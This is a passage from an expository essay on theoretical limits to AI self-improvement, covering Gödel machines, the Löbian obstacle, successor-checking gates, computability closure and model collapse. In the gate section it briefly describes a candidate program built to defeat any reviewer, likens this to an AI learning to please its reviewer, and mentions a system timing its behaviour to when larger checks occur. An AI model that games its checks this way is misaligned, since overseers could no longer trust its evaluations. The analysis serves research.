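Hegelich and colleagues say their trigger resolves the stopping problem. A monkey with this trigger would construct new purposes once it had mastered its existing skills.

But a plateau does not show that a system needs a new language. Hegelich and colleagues say that any growing body of experience will bring performance close to its ceiling, but their assumptions imply only that performance approaches some limit, which may be below that ceiling. For example, a chess student who practises only easy puzzles will level off far below what harder puzzles would have made possible. A trigger that fires only near the ceiling will never fire for this student, and one that fires at any plateau will have the student invent new chess concepts when harder puzzles would have been enough.

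The trigger also starts the search without guiding it. A monkey driven to find new purposes would still have to recognise that fire was worth pursuing. The instruction to look for new purposes is also itself a permanent purpose, similar to Goertzel's goal of maintaining and transcending oneself. This seems to conflict with Hegelich and colleagues' claim that a system with a fixed purpose remains limited by it, although such a general instruction may not limit the system very much.

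### New words that make problems solvable

A system can add axioms without gaining ability. For example, a navigation program that adds the axiom "no number equals itself plus one" will plan the same routes as before. A system can also gain ability from a definition that adds no logical strength.

For example, suppose a program searches by trying sequences built from ten basic instructions, and the solution it needs is 12 instructions long. There are a trillion sequences of that length. If the program names a six-instruction routine that appears in the solution, the routine counts as one instruction, and the solution shrinks to seven instructions chosen from 11. There are only about 19 million sequences of that length, so a program that can try a billion sequences will now find it. The original instructions could already express the solution, but the program could not have found it within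 a billion tries.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, judge new concepts by this kind of benefit. They use the term "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing concepts and making them stable enough to reuse, as opposed to recombining concepts that people have supplied. Two conditions determine whether a new concept, π, is worth having for a family of tasks, F. The compression condition is

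$$L(\pi) + \sum_{f\in F} L'_B(f) \;<\; \sum_{f\in F} L_B(f)$$

Here L(π) is the length of the concept's definition. L_B(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find within a search budget B, and L′_B(f) is that length after the concept is added. Suppose 20 programs of 100 symbols each contain the same 40-symbol routine. Defining the routine once takes 40 symbols and might shorten each program to 65, which reduces the total from 2,000 symbols to 1,340. The feasibility condition is that adding the concept lets the system solve some tasks within the budget that it could not solve before.

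The feasibility and compression conditions do not work well together. Cao and Yang count the length of an unsolved task as infinite. If the feasibility condition holds, at least one task was unsolved before, so the total on the right side of the compression condition is infinite. The compression condition then holds for any concept, however long its definition, if the system can solve every task afterwards. But if 100 tasks were unsolved and the concept made 99 of them solvable, the remaining one would make the left side infinite too, and the concept would fail. One repair is to compare lengths only for tasks that the system could solve both before and after.

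### Judging a new concept

The model by Hegelich and colleagues includes a step that selects a successor, but no standard for preferring one decisive successor to another. Cao and Yang call a closely related difficulty the "verifier gap". Sometimes the standard is clear but the result takes a long time, as with a new drug that needs years of trials. In harder cases, existing tests cannot detect a concept's value, because its value lies in questions that nobody could ask without it. Cao and Yang give the example of entropy, which mattered because of the theories and technologies it later made possible.

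Cao and Yang draw two warnings from the computer scientist Douglas Lenat's attempts to build programs that invent concepts. Eurisko could revise its own rules for judging which ideas were worth pursuing, but some of these rules received undeserved credit. An earlier program, AM, seemed to invent mathematical concepts, but Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the programming language it was written in, in which random changes to short programs often happened to produce meaningful mathematics. Cao and Yang conclude that an observer's impression that something new has emerged is not enough, and that one should remove the concept and see whether performance suffers.

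DreamCoder, a more recent system, picks out fragments that recur in the programs it writes and adds them to a library for later tasks. Its vocabulary grows, but people supply the tasks and the tests. Cao and Yang place DreamCoder at level 2 of a four-level scale of autonomy. Systems at level 0 only answer, and those at level 1 improve their answers against a fixed test. A system at level 3 would invent concepts across many fields and revise its own tests, and Cao and Yang knew of no clear example in July 2026.

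The scale measures how independent a system is of human-supplied concepts and tests, rather than how important its results are. A system that relies on a fixed proof checker and invents no concepts stays at level 1 whatever theorems it proves. Cao and Yang also assert that no current AI system, if it had never encountered mathematics, could invent the concept of number from seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people. They do not report testing this, and they say their framework still needs controlled experiments.

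Cao and Yang's remedies conflict. They want a system to keep a concept in its permanent memory only as long as it keeps proving useful, but they also want to preserve concepts that look useless, because some will matter later. A strict rule would probably have discarded entropy before it proved useful, while a lenient one would fill the memory with useless concepts. Cao and Yang suggest using a population of explorers, as human science does, so that one may keep a concept that another abandons. They also suggest estimating a concept's value by how much it compresses the system's observations, and correcting the estimate when real results arrive. Neither suggestion determines how long a system should wait before it gives up on a concept.

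## Can a system prove that its successor is better?

The strictest way to judge a successor is to require, before the change takes effect, a proof that it will do better than the current system. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) presents a complete design based on this requirement. Later results concern what any check on a successor can achieve, with or without proofs.

### The Gödel machine

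A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver that acts on the environment and collects reward. The other is a proof searcher that looks for a rewrite of the machine's code, together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code (including the proof searcher itself), whatever the designers know about the environment, and a utility function u, which is typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime.

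Before it makes a rewrite, the machine must prove a statement that Schmidhuber calls the target theorem. In simplified form, it is

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{leave the code as it is})$$

Once the searcher finds a proof, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace any of its code.

Suppose a machine earns one point per job, takes two seconds over each, and has 1,000 seconds left. A rewrite of its code would take 100 seconds to install and halve the time per job, so the machine would finish 900 jobs instead of 500. With only 150 seconds left, it would finish 50 instead of 75, and the rewrite would not be worth making. If the machine keeps its current code, its proof searcher also keeps running and might soon find a much better rewrite. So even with 1,000 seconds left, the machine has to prove that installing this rewrite now is better than continuing to search, not just that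 900 points is more than 500.

Because the proof covers the option of waiting, Schmidhuber calls each rewrite "globally optimal". The proof shows only that a rewrite is better than waiting for another one. It doesn't show that the new program is the best possible, or indicate when the machine will find its first rewrite. Schmidhuber assumes that the axioms are consistent, but the guarantee requires them to be true. A machine that reasoned from the false but consistent axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" could prove that a useless rewrite was valuable.

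The search can also be extremely slow. Schmidhuber's default searcher tries every program that might print a suitable proof, and gives a program of n bits about 1/2ⁿ of the running time. A 40-bit program that needs one second on its own would take about 35,000 years to finish, unless the machine found a way to speed up its search first. *Gödel Machines* describes a design, not a working system, though *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, mentions an early attempt by Steunebrink and Schmidhuber in 2012 to implement the design.

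Schmidhuber concedes that even with unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove. Hegelich and colleagues point out that it may replace its axioms only with theorems that follow from the original ones, and may change its utility function only if it can prove that the change is better according to the current function. It therefore cannot take even the first step in Turing's sequence of ever stronger theories, because the consistency of its axioms does not follow from them. No Gödel machine is open-ended by Hegelich and colleagues' definition, however much it rewrites itself.

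### The Löbian obstacle

Incompleteness causes a more specific problem when the successor will also act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

Suppose a parent program has a goal and takes an action only if its theory, T, proves that the action will achieve the goal. It could build a child that follows the same rule with the same theory but runs faster. The child is useful because it will find actions that the parent has not found, so the parent cannot check those actions one by one. It needs a general argument that any action the child takes will achieve the goal.

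The parent can easily prove that the child takes only actions that T proves will achieve the goal. To conclude that an action will achieve the goal, the parent also needs the premise that if T proves this, then it is true. But by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. The parent can therefore prove the premise only for actions that it could prove, without the premise, will achieve the goal.

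Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's second theorem. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but does not prove φ. Then adding the negation of φ to T gives a consistent theory. This new theory proves that T does not prove φ, because otherwise φ would follow, contradicting its negation. But T fails to prove φ exactly when the new theory is consistent, so the new theory proves its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

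A parent can still approve a child that relies on a weaker theory. In a stack of theories where each has axioms stating that whatever the theory below it proves is true, a program at level 50 can approve a child at level 49, which can approve a grandchild at level 48. Turing's sequence grows stronger at each step, but programs that require proof must move down it with each generation. From any finite level, they eventually reach level 0, where a program cannot approve a successor.

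The obstacle does not prevent every self-change. A parent can approve a faster sorting routine by proving that it sorts correctly, without having to trust the routine's reasoning in general. A Gödel machine can also make such rewrites. It probably meets the obstacle when a rewrite gives a new proof searcher control over later rewrites, because the benefit then depends on proofs the searcher has not yet found.

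One partial escape is to replace proof with probability. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a system that gives every sentence φ a probability P(φ), including sentences about P itself. They require that

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1$$

The corner brackets turn φ into a code number so other sentences can refer to it. In words, if the system assigns φ a probability strictly between a and b, then it assigns probability 1 to the statement that φ's probability is in that range.

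The system avoids the old paradoxes because it need not be certain of the exact values of its own probabilities. Let G be the sentence "G has a probability below 0.5". If G's probability were below 0.5, the system would be certain of that, and therefore of G, so the probability would be 1. If it were above 0.5, the system would be certain that G was false, so the probability would be 0. The probability must therefore be exactly 0.5. The system is certain that it lies within any range around 0.5, however narrow, such as 0.499 to 0.501. But it cannot be certain that the probability is exactly 0.5, because it would then also be certain that G was false.

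Christiano and colleagues proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, so a system can describe its own beliefs to any desired precision without contradiction. This is only a partial escape. No program can compute the assignment, because such a program could separate the provable sentences of arithmetic from the refutable ones, which is impossible. The assignment also doesn't give a parent full trust in a child with the same beliefs. The conditional probability of G, given that G has a probability below 0.5, is 1, because the condition is G itself. A parent that trusted the child's estimates would assign a conditional probability below 0.5.

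### The candidate that defeats every gate

Checks other than proof also have limits, as *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper defines a gate as any program that compares an old system with a proposed replacement, always finishes, and either accepts or rejects the replacement. Software tests can serve as a gate, as can an AI reviewer. A gate is sound if it never accepts a replacement that is no better, and complete if it never rejects one that is better. The main result is that no gate can be both sound and complete for all programs.

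They prove it with a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually prints 1 when given the input 0, and scores 0 otherwise. The old program prints 0, so it scores 0. The replacement does the following:

1. It obtains a copy of its own code.
2. It runs the gate on the old program and itself.
3. If the gate accepts, it prints 0. If the gate rejects, it prints 1.

If the gate accepts this replacement, the replacement scores 0 and the gate has accepted something no better than the old program. If the gate rejects it, the replacement scores 1 and the gate has missed an improvement. The first step is legitimate because, by Kleene's recursion theorem, a program can always be written to use its own code. The construction is much like that of Turing's program D, which would halt exactly when it does not halt.

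The argument works for any score that depends only on what a program does, as long as some program scores higher than another. Moser and colleagues also consider an easier task, in which a searcher only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is any, rather than judge every candidate. The searcher may read the code that generates the list. A proposer can still defeat the searcher by listing first a program that prints 0 if the searcher picks it and 1 otherwise, then filling the rest of the list with copies of the old program.

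Changing the kind of gate does not help much. A gate that tosses coins and errs at most a third of the time could be replaced by a program that tries every possible sequence of tosses and takes the majority answer. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. If the gate has a memory, some candidate defeats it in each state the memory can reach. The theorems do not cover a gate that consults a person, but this is not evidence that people judge such programs correctly.

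Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their first result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which shows that no program can decide any non-trivial property of what programs do. If the old program prints 0, the gate has to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever print 1, which is as hard as the halting problem. The self-reference in candidates that run the gate makes the failure easy to see and resembles what happens when an AI learns to please its reviewer, but banning such candidates would not make the general problem solvable.

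A Gödel machine avoids the contradiction by giving up completeness. A gate that accepts an update only if it comes with a valid proof can be sound, but Moser and colleagues show that it must miss infinitely many improvements. A program can list every provable improvement by searching through all possible proofs, but no program can list every improvement. If the gate missed only finitely many, a program could list them all by adding the missing ones to the provable ones.

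With this simple score, every missed improvement involves an old program that runs forever. Anyone can confirm that a new program prints 1 by running it until it does, but there may be no proof that the old one never will. A proof-based gate therefore misses no improvements when the old program is known to stop and print 0. It would miss a wider range of improvements if the score also depended on endless behaviour in the new program, such as never crashing.

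### What a time limit restores

Checking becomes possible when the gate has fixed limits. Suppose a program scores 1 only if it prints 1 within a million steps, and the gate checks 1,000 proposals, each generated within a set time. The gate can run them all, so it will accept only improvements by this score and will find one if the list contains any. The self-referential candidate fails because it would have to run the gate, which may take more than a billion steps, within its own limit of a million. The limits can vary from case to case, as long as the gate can calculate them beforehand.

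These guarantees apply to the limited score, not to the score people care about. Moser and colleagues show how far the two can diverge, using a series of updates that needs no trickery. In a version with ten tasks, the first program can solve all ten, but too slowly to meet the time limit. Each update makes the program faster at one task but unable to do another.

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly | Not solved | Limited score | True score |
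|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Every update meets the gate's standard, but after five updates the system has lost half its ability. A longer time limit would reveal the loss, so Moser and colleagues recommend occasional checks with a larger time budget. They leave open how fast the loss can grow if the system learns when those checks will happen.

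### Knowing one's own code

The recursion theorem that defeats the gate also has a constructive use. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, use it to build a program that simulates itself and can modify any part of itself. They start from John von Neumann's idea that machines below some critical level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complex as themselves. They suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can form and use a sufficiently complete description of itself, an ability they call introspection.

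Zhang and colleagues review the evidence and conclude that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". A model can partly monitor and comment on its own reasoning, but it lacks complete access to its parameters. They link this to the tendency of self-correcting models to stop improving after a few rounds. They present the threshold as a hypothesis and have no single number that measures it.

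Complete self-knowledge would not solve the problem of judging successors. The replacement that defeats the gate has a perfect copy of its own code, and Zhang and colleagues prove that improvement is undecidable in general even for their introspective programs. A full self-description is also not obviously necessary outside their formal setting, since evolution produced more capable organisms long before any of them knew about genes.

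*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) applies similar reasoning to general intelligence, which it defines relative to a set of tasks, how often each task comes up, a measure of performance, and limits on resources. Under this definition, a small change in how often the tasks come up can make a general system no longer general. The paper also argues that no program, including the system itself, can correctly certify general intelligence in every case, and concludes that plans for self-improvement that rely on such a certificate are "ill-posed".

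Few plans need one, however. A system replacing its search routine must show that the new routine searches better, not that the whole system is generally intelligent. For a finite set of tasks in a simulated world, with fixed limits on running time, a program could in principle run every case and calculate the result. The impossibility holds only when the set of tasks is too rich to check this way.

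### How far self-revision can reach

Gates concern single decisions about successors. Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, considers the whole process, including changes to the part of the system that makes the changes. The agent may also consult an outside source of answers, A, which could be a database or a teacher. Lu defines the agent's layer as

$$\mathcal{C}(A) = \{D : D \le_T A\}$$

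D is a set of yes-or-no questions, and D ≤_T A means that some program with access to A answers all of them correctly. The layer contains everything that a program with access to A could do, however slowly it runs.

By the closure theorem, an agent cannot leave its layer by revising itself. If a program with access to A can carry out each revision, and the whole process always stops with the right answer to the questions in D, then D was already in C(A). The proof treats the agent's code as data, so one fixed program can simulate the agent, its improver, the improver's replacement, and so on through every revision. That program answers the questions in D using only A. Self-revision therefore cannot let the agent solve the halting problem for programs that consult A.

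The theorem does not limit practical improvement. In one of Lu's examples, an agent with a slow but correct method stores its answers in a table, so it can answer more and more questions instantly. It keeps improving without end but stays in the same layer. A single layer is broad enough to include both a beginner's chess program and a perfect one, since a computer could in principle work out every possible game.

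To leave its layer, an agent needs a source of answers that no program with access to A could compute. A finite file of answers is not enough, because the agent's code could include it. In a weaker sense, an agent can go further by guessing. To guess whether a program halts, it can start with "no", run the program, and change the guess to "yes" if the program stops. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right for every program. But there is no general way to tell when a "no" is final, so the agent may not know that its guess is right.

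Jiří Wiedermann drew a bolder conclusion from computability in *A Computability Argument Against Superintelligence* (2012). He placed human-level intelligence no higher than Σ₂, a class of problems that ask whether there is some x for which every y passes a mechanical test. The difficulty of some of these problems grows faster than any computable function, so he argued that even exponential growth in computing power could not take machines beyond the human level. This is a demanding notion of superintelligence, because a machine could outperform people at everything they actually do while solving only computable problems. Closure results like Lu's do not rule that out.

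Chen and colleagues report a "separation result" in their July 2026 survey, and take it to mean that repeated internal revision cannot produce the qualitative jump in capability that many accounts of recursive self-improvement assume. Their source is an earlier version of Lu's paper, then called *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, which Lu has since revised considerably. The earlier version said that ordinary use of a model stays within its layer, and presented training as the main practical way for a system to absorb outside guidance and reach a stronger layer. The current version says that training on finite data does not by itself establish a move to a stronger layer. It also explicitly extends closure to agents that rewrite their own improvers, proves a general result about repeated limits that was previously in part a conjecture, and warns that closure does not imply that future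 gains will be small. Lu's work therefore supports the survey's claim only if "capability" means a system's layer rather than its performance.

### Learning a rule and knowing that it is complete

Lu's main positive example is an agent that learns a hidden rule by asking a teacher questions and must decide when it no longer needs the teacher. Suppose the agent asks about the numbers 3, 5, 6 and 1. The rule selects some, all or none of a number's last three binary digits and gives 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1s, so there are eight possible rules. The real one selects the left and right digits, but the agent does not know this.

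| Query | Last three digits | Teacher's answer | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 011 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 101 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 110 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 001 | 1 | 1 |

After the first two answers, the rule must select either the middle digit alone or the left and right digits. Asking about 6 would not help, because both rules give the same answer. The agent could have predicted this, since adding the digits of 3 and 5 without carrying gives the digits of 6. The digits of 1 are not a combination of the earlier ones, so asking about 1 shows which rule is correct. The agent now knows the rule for every number, including those it never asked about. Three well-chosen questions are always enough, and fewer never are, because each answer can at best halve the eight possibilities.

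The agent may rewrite its method of choosing questions as it goes. A fixed safeguard replaces any wasted question with a useful one from a list supplied in advance, so a bad rewrite cannot prevent the agent from finishing.

The certainty depends on knowing that only three digits matter. Suppose the rule might also use a fourth feature, which is 1 for the number x only if a certain program halts within x steps. If the program never halts, three questions are enough. If it halts after a trillion steps, the agent also needs to ask about some number above a trillion. To know when to stop asking, the agent would have to know whether the program halts. Lu proves that when the features can be arbitrary programs, working out which questions are sufficient is as hard as the halting problem. An agent can therefore learn the rule easily and still find it hard to prove that it has.

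Lu also tested several ways of deciding when to drop the teacher, using rules with 8, 12 or 16 digits. In one of the three settings, all inputs came from the full range. In the other two, only 10% or 1% did, and the rest came from a narrow set. Each combination of rule length and setting had 200 tasks, for 1,800 in all. Lu counted a decision as bad if the agent dropped the teacher while its own true error rate was above 2%. The table leaves out the simplest method, which was to ask for one answer per digit and stop.

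| When the agent drops the teacher | Dropped, 10% setting | Bad, 10% setting | Answers used, 10% setting | Dropped, 1% setting | Bad, 1% setting | Answers used, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After two answers per digit | 100% | 33.8% | 24 | 100% | 0% | 24 |
| When its predictions stop changing | 99.8% | 32.2% | 27 | 100% | 0.7% | 24 |
| After passing a test for 2% error | 88% | 0% | 1,033 | 90.7% | 0% | 953 |
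| When random inputs prove the rule | 76% | 0% | 29 | 4.8% | 0% | 47 |
| When chosen questions prove the rule | 100% | 0% | 12 | 100% | 0% | 12 |

An agent that has learnt the rule for the narrow set but not for the full range gets about half of the rarer inputs wrong. In the 10% setting, its overall error rate is about 5%, which is above the 2% target. In the 1% setting, it is about 0.5%, so the agent can easily meet the target without proving the whole rule. The two standards therefore gave different results in the 1% setting. An agent that waited for random inputs to prove the rule almost never dropped the teacher, because the inputs it needed rarely turned up. The agent that aimed for 2% error dropped the teacher in nine tasks out of ten, and was then wrong about 0.3% of the time on average.

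At each of up to eight checks, that agent had to answer 252 fresh questions correctly. An agent with an error rate above 2% has less than a 0.63% chance of passing a check, which keeps the chance of a wrong approval over all eight below 5%. The method that used the fewest resources also gave the most certainty, but only because Lu supplied a complete list of useful questions. The experiment took under six seconds and used no language models, so it illustrates the logic of stopping but does not estimate the resources real AI systems would need.

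### Testing instead of proving

One objection to all these theorems is that nobody needs a perfect gate. The theorems are worst-case results about all possible programs, and the programs that people and AI systems write are not chosen to defeat the check. Moser and colleagues agree that their theorems do not rule out self-improvement or useful gates in restricted settings. Chen and colleagues note that no impossibility theorem in their survey limits what bounded self-improvement can achieve when people choose its direction. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, keeps much of Schmidhuber's idea but replaces the proof with a benchmark.

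The reply is right that improvement can happen without proof. Requiring proof would have ruled out most of the improvements people have made to software, since programmers usually establish that a change helps by trying it. But testing covers only behaviour within its time limit, as the ten-task example shows, and only inputs like those in the test. Lu also proves that any finite set of answers is consistent with both a source within an agent's layer and one far outside it, so tests alone cannot establish that a system has moved to a higher layer.

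Errors also accumulate over a long chain of successors. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad candidates, and the system proposes 50 bad ones, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets through. This is easier to fix than the Löbian obstacle. To keep the total risk at 5% forever, the system can allow the first candidate a 2.5% chance of passing wrongly and halve that chance for each later candidate. If passing means answering every question correctly, and a bad candidate is one with an error rate above 2%, the first candidate needs 183 test questions and each later one needs about 34 more than the last, so the fiftieth needs 1,864.

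A chain of tested successors can therefore continue indefinitely with modest, slowly increasing effort, whereas a chain that requires proof runs out of levels. But testing guarantees only that each accepted version makes few errors on the kind of questions tested. Showing that version 50 is better than version 49 would require a direct comparison, and the guarantee no longer holds if the system moves on to different kinds of task. Testing also requires a supply of fresh questions with correct answers. If the system wrote both the questions and the answers, it would only be checking that it agreed with itself.

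## Can a closed system keep producing new knowledge?

A closed system receives no information from outside after it starts. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion often assume a nearly closed system, an AI that needs less and less help from people as it improves itself. Three mathematical arguments suggest that a closed system would eventually stop producing new knowledge. Matt Mahoney, and later Hegelich and colleagues, counted the bits a program can add to itself. Hector Zenil studied what happens to a model that trains on its own output.

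### How many bits a program can add to itself

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked for a model of recursive self-improvement (RSI) in which agents work out for themselves how to improve. He excluded genetic algorithms, where an outside test selects the winners, and simulations in which agents receive advice.

His own attempt, a 2010 paper that Yampolskiy summarises, represents a goal as a function G that scores every possible output. A program has the goal if extra running time never lowers its score and enough extra time always raises it. One program improves on another if both have the goal and, roughly speaking, the first gets ahead at some point and the second never permanently overtakes it. A self-improving program prints its successor when it receives the input −1. The successor does the same, and each version improves on the one before.

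Suppose the goal is to print large numbers. Version n of a program prints n × t when given t steps, and prints a copy of itself with n increased by one when given −1. By these definitions, the program improves itself forever.

To reconstruct version n of any such program, one needs only the first version and the number n, because running each version on −1 gives the next. Therefore

$$K(P_n) \le K(P_1) + 2\log_2 n + C$$

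C is the fixed length, in bits, of the instruction to repeat the step. The number n has about log₂ n binary digits, and twice that many bits are enough to write it and mark where it ends. If the first version has a complexity of a million bits, the billionth can have at most about 60 bits more, plus C. Yampolskiy takes the bound to mean that self-improving programs could gain very little knowledge in practice.

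In *A model of RSI*, Denis (2008), a member of the same mailing list, responded to an early draft by arguing that self-rewriting is an illusion, because one can always treat the changing code as data for a fixed program. Mahoney agreed that his definitions did not separate recursive self-improvement from a simple program that gives better answers when it has more time. He wanted to capture improvement that uses only information available at the start. He counted computer-aided design of faster computers as an example, but not machine learning, schooling or evolution. But chip designers measure their test chips, and each measurement is new information, so his example seems to fail his standard.

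### Endless novelty from a fixed program

Hegelich and colleagues use almost the same reasoning for systems that extend their own language. Their theorem concerns the history H_n, which is the list of all the successive systems from $\mathcal{F}_0$ to $\mathcal{F}_n$. They assume persistent novelty, which means that someone who already had the whole history would still need some minimum number of extra bits to specify the next system. With a small allowance for bookkeeping, these bits add up:

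$$K(H_n) \ge K(H_0) + cn$$

Here c is the number of new bits per step. The theorem also holds if novelty arrives irregularly, as long as its average rate stays steady.

Now suppose that a fixed program produces the history from a fixed starting state, with no further input. Anyone can recover H_n by running the program until it has produced $\mathcal{F}_n$, so

$$K(H_n) \le K(\text{program and starting state}) + 2\log_2 n + C$$

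The first expression grows linearly with n and the second only logarithmically, so they eventually contradict each other. Therefore, no fixed program can produce persistent novelty on its own.

A system may run for many steps before it reaches the bound. If we ignore C and the complexity of the first system, a million-bit program that adds one new bit per step has a history that needs 1,000 bits at step 1,000, while the bound allows 1,000,020. The history reaches the bound only around step 1,000,040. Until then, the new bits can come from information the program contained from the start.

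Large AI models start with far more. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters could hold up to 16 trillion bits, most of them derived from human writing. If it added one bit per second, it would reach the bound in about 500,000 years. If it instead added a new conceptual framework every second, and each framework needed a million bits, it would reach the bound in about six months. The theorem proves that a limit exists, but the limit's practical importance depends on the size of the steps.

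Hegelich and colleagues list four things that could change to get around the limit: the system's language, its transition rules, the external information available to it, and its description of itself. Only a change in external information is enough by itself. If a fixed program changes the language, the rules or the self-description, the whole process is still a fixed program with a fixed starting state, so the same limit applies. Lu's closure theorem relies on the same kind of simulation.

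A group of ten agents with 100 possible states each has 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ joint states, so if the group is deterministic and has no other memory, it must eventually repeat itself. Hegelich and colleagues prove that a shared external memory of unlimited size removes this bound. If that memory starts out blank, however, the logarithmic bound remains, because a computer with unlimited memory is still running a fixed program. In their account, the novelty comes from agents that admit different signals from their environment and pass on what they find. The novelty disappears if all the agents start out identical and follow the same deterministic procedure, so the extra bits come from the environment and the group only shares them.

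### Models that train on their own output

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, starts from model collapse, the tendency of a generative model to lose variety and accuracy when it trains on text or images that earlier models produced. Rare kinds of output usually disappear first. He represents the training data for the next model as a mixture:

$$P'_t = \alpha_t P + (1-\alpha_t) Q_t$$

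Each new model learns to imitate a mixture of real data, with distribution P, and the current model's output, with distribution Q_t. The share of external signal in the mixture is α_t. Zenil argues that if α_t shrinks to zero, variety decays and the model's errors accumulate. If α_t stays above some positive level and the model can represent any distribution exactly, the model converges to P. With a constant share of 10%, about 12% of the original error remains after 20 rounds.

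Repeated resampling illustrates how variety is lost. Suppose a model memorises 100 sentences, and each successor memorises 100 sentences drawn at random from its predecessor's, with repeats allowed. Diversity is the chance that two random picks from a collection differ. With probability 1/100, both picks land on the same entry. Otherwise they come from independent draws, which differ as often as two picks from the previous collection did. On average, each round therefore multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of sentences. With N = 100, about 37% of the original diversity is left on average after 100 rounds, and eventually every sentence is the same.

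A small amount of fresh material prevents this. If each draw has a 5% chance of being a sentence from outside the system that differs from all the others, diversity settles at about 91%.

The decay also depends on the sample size staying fixed. If the model draws 100 sentences in the first round and doubles that number each round, about 98% of the diversity survives indefinitely without fresh material. Zenil's theorem on the loss of variety assumes a fixed sample size, so it does not show that every closed training loop collapses.

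Errors accumulate in a similar way. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 100 measurements, and heights have a standard deviation of 10 cm. The typical error is 1 cm. If each successor estimates the average from 100 heights that its predecessor generated, with the same standard deviation, it adds another error of about that size. The estimate drifts at random, and after 99 successors it is typically off by 10 cm.

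If each generation adds its invented heights to the existing data instead of replacing it, each new error counts for less than the one before. The variance is then at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, about 1.64, so the typical error never exceeds 1.3 cm. The share of real measurements still shrinks to zero, as in the case Zenil warns about. His model does not cover this arrangement, because its synthetic data always comes from the current model or models.

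Zenil has a second result that does not depend on these details. By the data-processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory, processing data cannot increase the information it contains about its source. In the height example, the typical error never falls below the 1 cm left by the first 100 measurements, however the models process the data they generate. A closed system can avoid collapse, but it still cannot learn any fact about the world that its starting data does not determine.

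Some evidence suggests that this kind of stagnation occurs in practice. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which nine language models revised their drafts of literary translations across seven language pairs. The revisions mostly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to correct the meaning. They also moved the text towards the reviser's habits. The survey also cites an influential earlier result that language models mostly cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and sometimes make it worse.

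### Why more bits need not mean more knowledge

Mahoney and Hegelich et al. both measure novelty in bits, and repeated coin tosses can produce any number of bits. Suppose a system starts with a consistent theory of arithmetic. At each step, Rosser's version of Gödel's construction gives a sentence that the current theory can neither prove nor refute. The system tosses a coin and adds the sentence for heads or its negation for tails.

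Every theory in this series is consistent and settles a sentence that its predecessor could not. The history gains one incompressible bit per step, which is enough to satisfy the average form of the novelty condition. But Rosser's sentence is true whenever the theory is consistent, so about half of the new axioms are false. Hegelich and colleagues insist that the surplus of meaning is not randomness, but their formal condition counts only bits, so this system satisfies it.

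Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Complexity and Intelligence* (2008) that a closed, deterministic system can produce something more capable than what it started with. He accepts that such a system cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity, setting aside small terms such as the log n above. His example is a program that simulates a competition among 10⁴⁴ evolving organisms and prints the winner. The winner is no more complex than the program, though it may be far more capable than any organism in the first generation.

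The bound limits intelligence only if a more intelligent program must also be more complex. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply to a Twitter user who made that assumption, points out that a bad predictor can be very complex because it takes many bits to specify all its mistakes. A comment there compares two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores 100 measured points and joins them with straight lines. The other, which is simpler and predicts better, calculates a parabola from the ball's initial position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity.

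Yampolskiy offers a related proof that a program that cannot solve a problem cannot rewrite itself to solve it, because the rewriting would be part of its own solution. Informally, an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be as capable as the agent it produces. Yudkowsky compares this sort of reasoning to concluding that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist. The proof treats what a program could eventually bring about as something it can already do.

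A simple game shows how much a closed system can find out. Two players take turns removing one, two or three sticks from a pile, and whoever takes the last stick wins. A program given only these rules can work backwards from the end of the game. The player to move wins with one, two or three sticks left, and loses with four, because every move leaves the opponent one, two or three. With five, six or seven, the player can leave four and win. The program discovers that it should leave a multiple of four whenever it can. It has learned to play perfectly without receiving any information beyond the rules, and a short program can still describe everything it has learned.

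Self-play in chess and Go works the same way on a much larger scale. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, and in principle they determine the best move in every position. No computer could work through every position, so a player that trains against itself can still gain skill from rules it already knew.

Charles Bennett's notion of logical depth, from *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), measures what Kolmogorov complexity leaves out here:

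$$\mathrm{depth}_s(x) = \min\{\,\mathrm{time}(p) : p \text{ prints } x,\ |p| \le K(x) + s\,\}$$

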